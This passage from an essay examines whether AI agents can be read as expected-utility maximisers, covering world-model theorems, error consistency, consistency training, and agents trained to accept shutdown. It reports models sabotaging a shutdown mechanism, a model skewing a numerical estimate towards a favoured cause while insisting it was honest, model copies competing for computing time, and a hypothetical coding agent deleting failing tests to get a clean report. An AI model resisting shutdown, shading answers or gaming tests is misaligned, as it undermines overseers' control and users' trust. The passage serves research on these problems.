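If *P* is 0.7, *n* is 1,001 and the agent succeeds only half as often as it could, the error is still at most about 0.03. But the theorem does not apply to agents that optimize only for the next step. Richens and colleagues proved that the behavior of such an agent, even an optimal one, may give no information about these probabilities.

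They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

The original theorem covers only agents that do not randomise and that observe the whole state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed both restrictions, though the recovered model is less accurate for agents that randomise. This matters for language models, which usually randomise their output.

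In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) assumed good average performance instead of success on every goal. If one bet wins 80% of the time and its opposite wins 20% of the time, an agent that takes the wrong bet with probability *w* has a success rate that is lower than the best possible rate by a fraction 0.75*w*. A 3% shortfall means the agent takes the wrong bet 4% of the time. Nayebi also showed that when an agent cannot observe everything, good performance requires a memory that works like a set of beliefs, but only for distinctions that the tasks test. A coding agent could therefore have accurate expectations about software and poor ones about anything its tasks never involve.

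An earlier theorem concerns changes in the environment rather than in the goal. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that performs well under a large enough range of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model. They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. To make good decisions immediately, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. The proof covers only decisions that do not affect the environment.

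All these results support the probability half of Savage's representation but not the utility half, because the experimenter supplies the goals or the utility function. An agent that can pursue thousands of different goals on request may have no stable goal of its own. The results also differ from Savage's in what they establish about belief. Richens and colleagues note that an observer may be able to fit probabilities and utilities even to an agent that acts at random, whereas their theorem shows that the policy of an agent that meets its conditions contains accurate information about the real environment. The theorem does not show that the agent uses this information to plan, or that it would state the same probabilities if asked.

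### Systematic and erratic errors

If training gives models stable goals that differ from the intended ones, their failures should be systematic, whereas models without stable goals should fail differently from one attempt to the next. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how consistent the errors were for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. They generally ran each task at least 30 times and split the error into squared bias, which comes from the model's average behaviour, and variance, which comes from differences between attempts. They called variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence".

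For example, suppose a coding agent's program passes a test in 70% of attempts. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average squared error is 0.3. The squared bias is 0.3² = 0.09, and the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so variance accounts for 70% of the error. For an agent that always fails the test, variance accounts for none of the error.

Hägele and colleagues found that the share of a model's error due to variance rose as the model reasoned for longer or took more actions, even when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models were less erratic on easy questions but tended to be more erratic on the hardest ones, although that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained models to imitate a program that minimises a mathematical function step by step. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the models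 learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

Averaging over several attempts made o4-mini much less erratic. In the example above, averaging ten attempts would cut the variance from 0.21 to 0.021 and its share from 70% to 19%. An agent that acts in the world often cannot average its attempts, because it cannot undo the first one.

*Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* objects that this share does not measure coherence in the usual sense. A model with a tiny bias and a slightly larger variance counts as highly incoherent, even if it hardly ever fails. In the coding example, the share for a single test always equals the pass rate, so an agent that improves from 70% to 95% looks more erratic. In the discussion, one of the paper's authors conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency". Another defended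 the conclusion that errors do not consistently become less erratic as models become more capable.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding that longer attempts are more erratic. Long chains of reasoning may justify more of the possible answers than short ones can, in which case the pattern would come from the questions and not the models. This seems a fair objection to the causal claim, but erratic long attempts make an agent's behaviour harder to predict whatever the cause.

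*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) examined repeated attempts at tool-use tasks by models from 11 families. When a model always failed a task, it tended to take the same wrong path. When it sometimes succeeded, its attempts varied most, and the failures came from gradual drift away from the usual successful approach. A single utility function could explain the repeated wrong path more easily than the drift. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared four models and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the most accurate and the most consistent. It averaged 2.3 different sequences of actions over repeated runs of a task, compared with 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. Consistent runs were more often correct, but this pattern reversed on the hardest tasks for three of the four models.

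None of these models is among the strongest of December 2026, and the studies measured success at assigned tasks, not the models' own preferences.

### Training for consistency

Developers can also reward consistency directly. Andrews's score for subjective expected utility could serve as a training penalty, and Andrews also proposes a penalty for inconsistent probabilities. This second penalty is the largest profit per dollar staked that someone could guarantee by betting against the model. If a person gives heads a 60% chance and tails a 70% chance, a bettor can sell them a bet that pays 50 cents on heads for 30 cents, and one that pays 50 cents on tails for 35 cents. The bettor collects 65 cents and pays out 50 cents whichever way the coin lands. That is a profit of 15 cents on a total stake of one dollar, so the penalty is 0.15. The penalty is zero exactly when some probability function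 fits all the answers.

Andrews describes several studies in which training improved consistency. Betz and Richardson (2023) made language models' probabilities more consistent by training them on their own output. Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate a program that applies Bayes's rule, and the improvement carried over to new tasks. Kim and colleagues (2026) used training to reduce violations of the requirement that an agent's current probability equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have later.

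Consistency can also improve without being trained for directly. Chandak and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for forecasts that matched real events, and the forecasts became more consistent with one another. This suggests that ordinary training for accuracy creates some pressure towards consistent probabilities, as we would expect from the theorems about world models. Training for accuracy does not do the same for values, because there is no correct answer in the world for the model's preferences to converge to.

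A penalty on inconsistent preferences would not determine which preferences the model ends up with. An agent that is indifferent among everything has no preference cycles, and neither does one with a consistent desire to cause harm. Andrews therefore recommends such penalties only as a supplement to other training. Developers would also have to choose which axioms to enforce. A penalty based on subjective expected utility would discourage ambiguity aversion, which some people may want in a system that faces real uncertainty.

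### Training agents to accept shutdown

Some researchers want to build agents that violate the axioms. Thornley proved that an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, and that an agent that prefers the button to be pressed will try to get it pressed. An agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. Thornley proposes building an agent with a preferential gap between being shut down early and being shut down late.

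*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the latest results, in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. A coding agent of this kind would prefer good code to bad code when both take an hour, but would have no preference between a run that ends after one hour and a run that ends after two. It should then choose between lengths at random, and so have no reason to spend effort prolonging a run.

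Cullen and colleagues' reward gives an agent less for choosing the same run length again. In a simplified version, an agent completes two runs, each either short or long. It can earn 1 in each run, but only 0.5 in the second if it repeats the first run's length. An agent that always chooses the same length earns 1.5. If the agent cannot remember the first run, it does best by choosing each length with probability one half, which earns 1.75 on average. Cullen and colleagues also judged performance relative to the maximum possible for the run's length. If a short run offers at most two coins and a long run at most five, collecting every coin counts as a perfect performance in either case.

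An agent trained in this way should behave as if it has a preferential gap between the two run lengths. If the long run offered six coins instead of five, an indifferent agent would start to favour it, but this agent should still choose between the lengths at random. A scalar reward cannot express incomparable goals, but it can produce choices that resemble a gap by rewarding a pattern over several runs. Rewarding each run on its own could at best make the two lengths equally good, which would give the agent no reason to randomise.

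The agents were near-optimal both at randomising over lengths and at performing well at each length. But they were tested in gridworlds, small simulated environments made of squares, so we don't yet know whether the method works for language models that carry out long tasks. Shutdown resistance would be a clear behaviour to test it on. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which models including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. Most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which normally takes priority, than when it was in the user's message.

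Benavoli and colleagues study a game in which a robot can act, do nothing or defer to a person who may stop it. Suppose an action has a 60% chance of being worth 1 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −1. Acting at once is worth 0.2 on average. If the person always decides correctly, they allow the action only when it is good, so deferring is worth 0.6. If they decide wrongly 30% of the time, deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.3, which is still better than acting. But a robot that is certain the action is good expects 1 from acting and only 0.7 from deferring, so it does not defer. Benavoli and colleagues prove that when people make mistakes, the robot stays under their control only if it is uncertain about what they want.

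Incomplete preferences make this harder because a robot that assumes a person's preferences are complete will mistake arbitrary picks between incomparable options for errors. In the example, if the robot estimates that the person is wrong 45% of the time, deferring is worth only 0.15, so it acts on its own. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that robots should allow for incomparable options when they learn what people want.

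One proposal for shutdown is to give agents lexicographic preferences, which rank options by one standard and use a second only to break ties. If obeying a shutdown instruction adds 100 to an agent's utility, the agent will disobey for a task worth 101, but an agent that ranks obedience first lexicographically won't disobey for any task. Savage's P6 rules out such preferences because it requires that a small enough chance of any consequence leave a strict preference unchanged.

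Giving obedience absolute priority also has a practical drawback. If even a one-in-a-billion chance of disobeying outweighs every task, the agent may spend all its effort reducing that chance and never start work. A designer would need to limit which risks count, for example by applying the priority only to actions that clearly contradict an instruction.

### Reasons to want consistent agents

Inconsistency causes problems even when shutdown isn't a concern. Andrews reports that Chadwick and colleagues (2025) found language models vulnerable to both money pumps and combinations of bets that guarantee a loss. Paleka and colleagues (2025) found that models with more consistent forecasts were also more accurate, so inconsistency can be a sign of errors before the outcomes are known. And if one utility function explains an agent's choices, people can try to infer it and object to it before the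 agent does something important. They can't do this if the agent's goals change from day to day, although an agent that consistently pursues a harmful goal could do more damage.

Developers may therefore want an agent whose preferences are consistent within a task but incomplete about when the task ends. Training for one could interfere with training for the other. If a developer penalises inconsistent choices and forces the agent to choose between shorter and longer runs, the agent's random answers will sometimes form cycles, and the penalty will push it to settle on a ranking. To keep these preferences incomplete, the developer would have to leave such comparisons out of the consistency training or let the agent answer that it has no preference.

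## What it means to read an agent as maximising expected utility

If a trained coding agent satisfied all seven of Savage's axioms, an observer who knew its probability and utility functions could calculate what it would do in a new situation, as long as those functions stayed the same.

An agent that satisfies the axioms could still have badly wrong beliefs. The axioms allow it to give every code change a 1% chance of containing a bug, or a 99% chance. It might also care only about the next five minutes, in which case it would have little reason to gather money or computing power for later. The observer's ability to predict its choices would also depend on what counts as a consequence.

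### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that describing an agent as an expected-utility maximiser can be empty. For any agent, we can treat a whole history (everything the agent observes and does from start to finish) as a single consequence. We can then assign utility 1 to every history in which each action is the one the agent would actually take in that situation, and utility 0 to the rest. The agent's actual behaviour yields 1 whatever it observes, and no other behaviour can yield more, so the agent maximises expected utility under any probabilities. This construction works equally well for a chess program and a robot that only twitches.

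According to *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, Shah argues that because any behaviour maximises some utility function and not all behaviour is directed at a goal, maximising some utility function does not make an agent goal-directed. The comment accepts this as technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also disagrees with Shah. She describes a goal-directed system as one that consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, and argues that coherence arguments push towards such behaviour.

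Shah's construction shows that nothing an agent does could count as evidence against its having preferences over all of Savage's acts, but it does not prove that the agent has them. Even a money pump would not be evidence against them. Suppose the coding agent has program A, pays a cent to swap it for B, another cent to swap B for C, and a third to get A back. If consequences are whole histories, an observer can say that the agent valued making this series of swaps more than keeping the three cents.

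### Limits on what counts as a consequence

The observer has to rule out that explanation to treat the circular trades as a mistake. Suppose a consequence is only the program and money the agent ends up with. The three trades then imply that the agent prefers A with three cents less to A with its original balance. A utility function can still fit this preference, because the agent might dislike money. If the observer also assumes that more money is never worse, no utility function fits the trades.

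A limit of this kind can also be too strict. A coding agent might accept a worse program rather than lie to its user, because it cares about how it gets a result as well as the result itself. An observer who considered only the final programs would mistake the agent's honesty for inconsistency.

Savage defines a consequence to include everything the agent cares about, so the agent's own concerns determine what counts as part of one. But an observer cannot learn those concerns from the definition, and asking a language model about them is of limited use. In practice the observer has to propose limits on what counts. They can do so fairly by choosing the limits before looking at the agent's choices, applying them to every choice, and checking whether the fitted utilities predict choices left out of the fitting. Shah's utility function would fail this check because nobody can write it down without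 already knowing what the agent will do.

Yamin and colleagues set a limit of this kind when they ruled out utilities that vary with the medical evidence. They explained that no observation can distinguish an agent whose values vary with the evidence from one whose beliefs do. So wherever a model's decisions carried information about the patient's condition, they counted that information as part of its beliefs. This convention is reasonable, but the researchers chose it, and the beliefs they attributed to the models depend partly on that choice.

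Facts about how people build an agent can also justify a limit. If developers score the coding agent only on its final program and the time it took, circular trades lower the score, so training discourages them. That is a good reason to expect the agent to care about results, but it depends on what the developers chose to score.

### Choosing as if, and containing

Even with sensible limits, a utility function that fits an agent's choices may not correspond to anything inside the agent. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, compare this with a bank machine, which is not a human teller even though we can describe it as one with a tireless work ethic.

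Their second example concerns Sherlock Holmes, who starts out as an expected-utility maximiser. A blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences as they were. He is now confident that a certain plan would endanger Irene Adler, and he wants her in danger, yet he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. Since his preferences have not changed, a theorem like Savage's assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before the blow, even though they no longer describe what he believes and wants.

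The theorem also leaves open which rule an agent follows. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, pointed out that the preferences in question also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless we simply assume the expected-utility framework. Meacham and Weisberg give an example in which a belief with probability *p* gets the number

*f* = 1/(1 − *p*) − 2.

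The coding agent gave its sixth change a probability of 0.647 of having no bug. On the new scale its beliefs look like this:

| Event | Probability *p* | Alternative number *f* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| no bug | 0.647 | 0.83 |
| bug | 0.353 | −0.45 |

The alternative numbers are not probabilities, because they add up to 0.38 and one of them is negative. But suppose the agent weights each utility by 1 − 1/(*f* + 2), where *f* is the alternative number. The weight for "no bug" is then 1 − 1/2.83, or 0.647, and every option gets the same value as before. We therefore cannot tell from the agent's choices whether it has probabilities and maximises expected utility or uses the alternative numbers with this other rule.

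Whether the two descriptions differ only as Celsius and Fahrenheit do depends on when two representations amount to the same thing. *Realism and representations in decision theory* examines this question and argues that without an answer, it is unclear what a probabilistic representation means. According to Meacham and Weisberg, Zynda treated as real only what all the representations share. The agent would then really think a bug less likely than no bug, but there would be no fact about how much less likely. Meacham and Weisberg object that the size of such differences in confidence matters. Hardly anyone needs to think before staking a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 rather than on George W. Bush being an alien, but people take longer to choose between Bush and Dick Cheney as the alien. The size of the gap in confidence seems to explain the difference in time.

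Meacham and Weisberg's main argument is a dilemma for anyone who uses a representation theorem to say what beliefs and desires are. The claim that the theorem's functions describe an agent's actual beliefs and desires could be empirical, but for people the evidence is against it, since many will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill but not on a $2,295 computer. Defining "belief" and "desire" as whatever the theorem assigns would make the claim true by definition. But then people who violate the axioms have no beliefs or desires in the new sense, and we have no reason to think the new terms match what we ordinarily mean.

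A more cautious version says only that *if* an agent satisfied the axioms, the functions would describe its mind. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this is a precise claim, made without evidence, about a kind of agent nobody has met. Their reply applies equally to predictions about future AI systems. But researchers have an advantage with these systems because they can inspect and alter a network's internal activity. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* therefore considers internal representations as well as dispositions to act. Suppose researchers found a quantity inside the coding agent that rose and fell with the chance of a bug, and that changing it made the agent run more or fewer tests. This would be evidence of a belief, and of a kind that no record of the agent's choices could provide.

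### Whether a good description is enough

Interpretivist philosophers, such as Daniel Dennett, hold that an agent has beliefs and desires if a description in those terms is compact and predicts its behaviour well, and that nothing more is required. For example, a list of an agent's choices between every pair of 500 outcomes needs 124,750 entries. A utility function describes the same choices with only 500 numbers, and together with probabilities it also covers every gamble on those outcomes.

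This standard excludes Shah's utility function, which is as long as a complete list of what the agent does. It also excludes describing the bank machine as a tireless teller. That description correctly predicts that the machine will pay out money all night, but wrongly predicts that it will call for help if a customer collapses. An interpretivist could say that Holmes still has his old beliefs if he goes on talking and acting exactly as before. If he began to talk about Adler with Moriarty's malice, a description of both his speech and his plans would have to change.

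The interpretivists' standard seems good enough for predicting familiar behaviour, but it is less reliable when circumstances change. Two coding agents might behave identically on a thousand tasks for different reasons. One estimates the risk of a bug and runs tests when the risk is high. The other runs tests whenever it finds a folder of them, and developers happened to include such a folder with every risky change. The same utility function fits both records, but on a risky change without a folder, the first agent would write its own test and the second would merge the change. Knowing what an agent contains is useful mostly for identifying which of several well-fitting descriptions will keep working.

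### Whether preferred outcomes motivate models

If a model's fitted utilities are desires in the ordinary sense, they should affect how it works towards an outcome, not only which option it picks when asked. Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They fitted utilities to seven models' choices about policies and about lives saved across various countries, religions and animal species. They then had the models write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese.

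Each prompt presented the task as a competition and told the model that a sponsor would fund an outcome if its entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. A panel of three language models compared the two texts in each of 8,400 pairs, in both orders and without seeing the outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman also ran three comparisons to check that the models could vary the quality of their writing and that the panel would notice.

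| Version tested | Compared with | How often the panel preferred the tested version | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| outcome the model ranks high | outcome it ranks low | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| instruction to make a great effort | no such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" (or translator, etc.) | "You are a skilled essayist" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| harmful outcome | no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

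The preferred outcomes made no reliable difference for any model on any task, and they did not produce better writing than prompts with no outcome. Telling the models to try harder improved their writing in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Zhou and Ackerman concluded that a model's coherent choices between outcomes are not evidence that those outcomes motivate it elsewhere.

An expected-utility maximiser could produce the same null result if extra effort did not lower its utility, because it would then do its best for any outcome it considered better than nothing, including the ones it ranked low. But the models cannot have been doing their best by default, because an instruction to try harder improved their work even when the prize was funding for a children's hospital. Suppose instead that effort lowers utility by 0.5 and raises the chance of winning by 0.1. An outcome with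 a utility of 10 then justifies the effort, since it adds 0.1 × 10 = 1 to expected utility, but an outcome with a utility of 2 adds only 0.2 and does not. Such an agent should have written better for some of the outcomes it preferred.

The models may also have doubted that any sponsor existed. They wrote worse when the outcome was harmful, which is some evidence that they took the prompts seriously, but training against harmful requests could have the same effect without any belief about what the sponsor would do. Writing quality is also an indirect measure, because effort may not show in the final result. *Motivation in Large Language Models (2026)* therefore measures effort separately from performance.

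Other experiments have found that models' values affect what they do. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet with a friend that would send a donation to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models' estimates shifted at least somewhat towards the side that favoured the good cause. In one example, the good cause would win if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 began with 54 million, revised its assumptions several times while insisting that it was being honest, and answered 36 million.

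Betley and colleagues also asked models which leisure activities they preferred. In a separate conversation, a user who wanted a tiebreaker asked the models to pick one of two activities at random. GPT models, Gemini models and some Claude models tended to pick the activities they had said they preferred. In an exploratory test, models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. Zhou and Ackerman looked for this kind of effect and did not find it.

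The giraffe experiment also makes belief harder to measure, because when a donation depends on a model's estimate, giving the estimate is an act with consequences. A model that gave more weight to the donation than to accuracy could adjust its answer without changing its belief, and an observer who took the answer as a belief would be misled.

Models' stated preferences match some kinds of behaviour better than others. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then perform the ones they chose. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences, and training objectives did not explain many of these, such as a preference for leisure. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, found that models gave more weight to a partner's payoff, and much more to the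 environment, when answering standard preference questions than their choices in strategic games implied. By the interpretivists' standard, utilities fitted to stated choices describe something real about these models, but only in some situations, which researchers have to identify by experiment.

### Which thing has the preferences

So far we have assumed that we know what "the agent" refers to. With a language model, it could be the weights, a role that a prompt assigns, a single conversation, or a team of copies working together. One of these can satisfy the axioms while another violates them.

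The weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, but they can produce many characters. GPT-4o's utilities as Bernie Sanders barely correlated with its utilities as Donald Trump, and *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models (2026)* is devoted to preferences that depend on a persona. Suppose a company runs the coding agent in two roles on alternate days, with these invented utilities:

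| Role | *Fast* | *Clear* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| performance engineer | 1 | 0.8 |
| maintainer | 0.8 | 1 |

Replacing one program with the other uses a minute of computing time, which lowers utility by 0.01 in either role. The performance engineer finds *Clear* in place and replaces it with *Fast*, for a gain of 0.19. The next day the maintainer changes it back, also for a gain of 0.19. After ten days of this, the company has the program it started with and has lost ten minutes of computing. Each role has a complete and transitive ranking and follows it, but if the weights are the agent, a single agent has used those ten minutes switching back and forth.

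An observer could make the weights coherent again by adding the role to each consequence, so that "*Fast*, as performance engineer" and "*Fast*, as maintainer" have different utilities. Shah's construction uses the same device on a larger scale. Adding the role may be worthwhile here, because the observer needs only four numbers to describe all the choices and predict what will happen on the eleventh day. With thousands of roles, or with roles whose rankings changed whenever someone reworded the prompt, the description would grow until it was little better than a list of the choices.

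A single conversation is a natural unit for asking whether a model can be exploited, since the model's memory of the options it has turned down may not last beyond the conversation. But a model can play more than one role in a conversation, for instance if a user asks halfway through for a review by a sceptical colleague.

Copies of a model can have conflicting goals even though they have the same weights. Suppose two copies also have the same prompt, and each assigns utility 1 to "my program passes its tests" and 0 to anything else. If only one hour of computing time is left, each copy's expected utility is higher if its own program gets the hour. Their utility functions are worded identically, but "my" refers to a different program in each, so the copies compete. If the prompt had given both copies the aim of getting as many of the team's programs as possible to pass, they could have agreed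 on who should use the hour. A team can therefore be incoherent even if every member is coherent, and a team that votes can have cyclic preferences, as the three engineers did.

There may be no general answer to which of these is the real agent. Someone who wants to know whether a model will sabotage a week-long project needs to study the roles and teams that will do the work. A developer deciding whether to release the weights has to consider every role that users might prompt the model to play.

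### Coherent preferences for bad outcomes

Savage's axioms don't restrict which consequences an agent prefers, so whichever unit satisfies them may still have a terrible utility function. Multiplying any bounded utility function by −1 gives a function that represents another agent that satisfies the axioms. With its utility function reversed in this way, the coding agent would prefer a broken program to a working one and choose the option most likely to break the program.

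A coherent agent can also have less obvious faults. Suppose the coding agent's utility is 1 if the test system reports no failures and 0 otherwise. It can try to repair the program, which has a 90% chance of producing a clean report, or delete the failing tests, which has a 99% chance. It maximises expected utility by deleting the tests. An agent that chose erratically would sometimes try to repair the program, so making it more consistent would make its behaviour worse in this case.

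People may find such faults more easily in a coherent agent, but they need a standard other than coherence to recognise them. Zhou and Ackerman note that the coherent rankings researchers find in language models often include preferences that the developers did not intend, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others. A model with that ranking could pass every test of completeness, transitivity and independence. The objection to the ranking is moral, so making the model more consistent would not resolve it.
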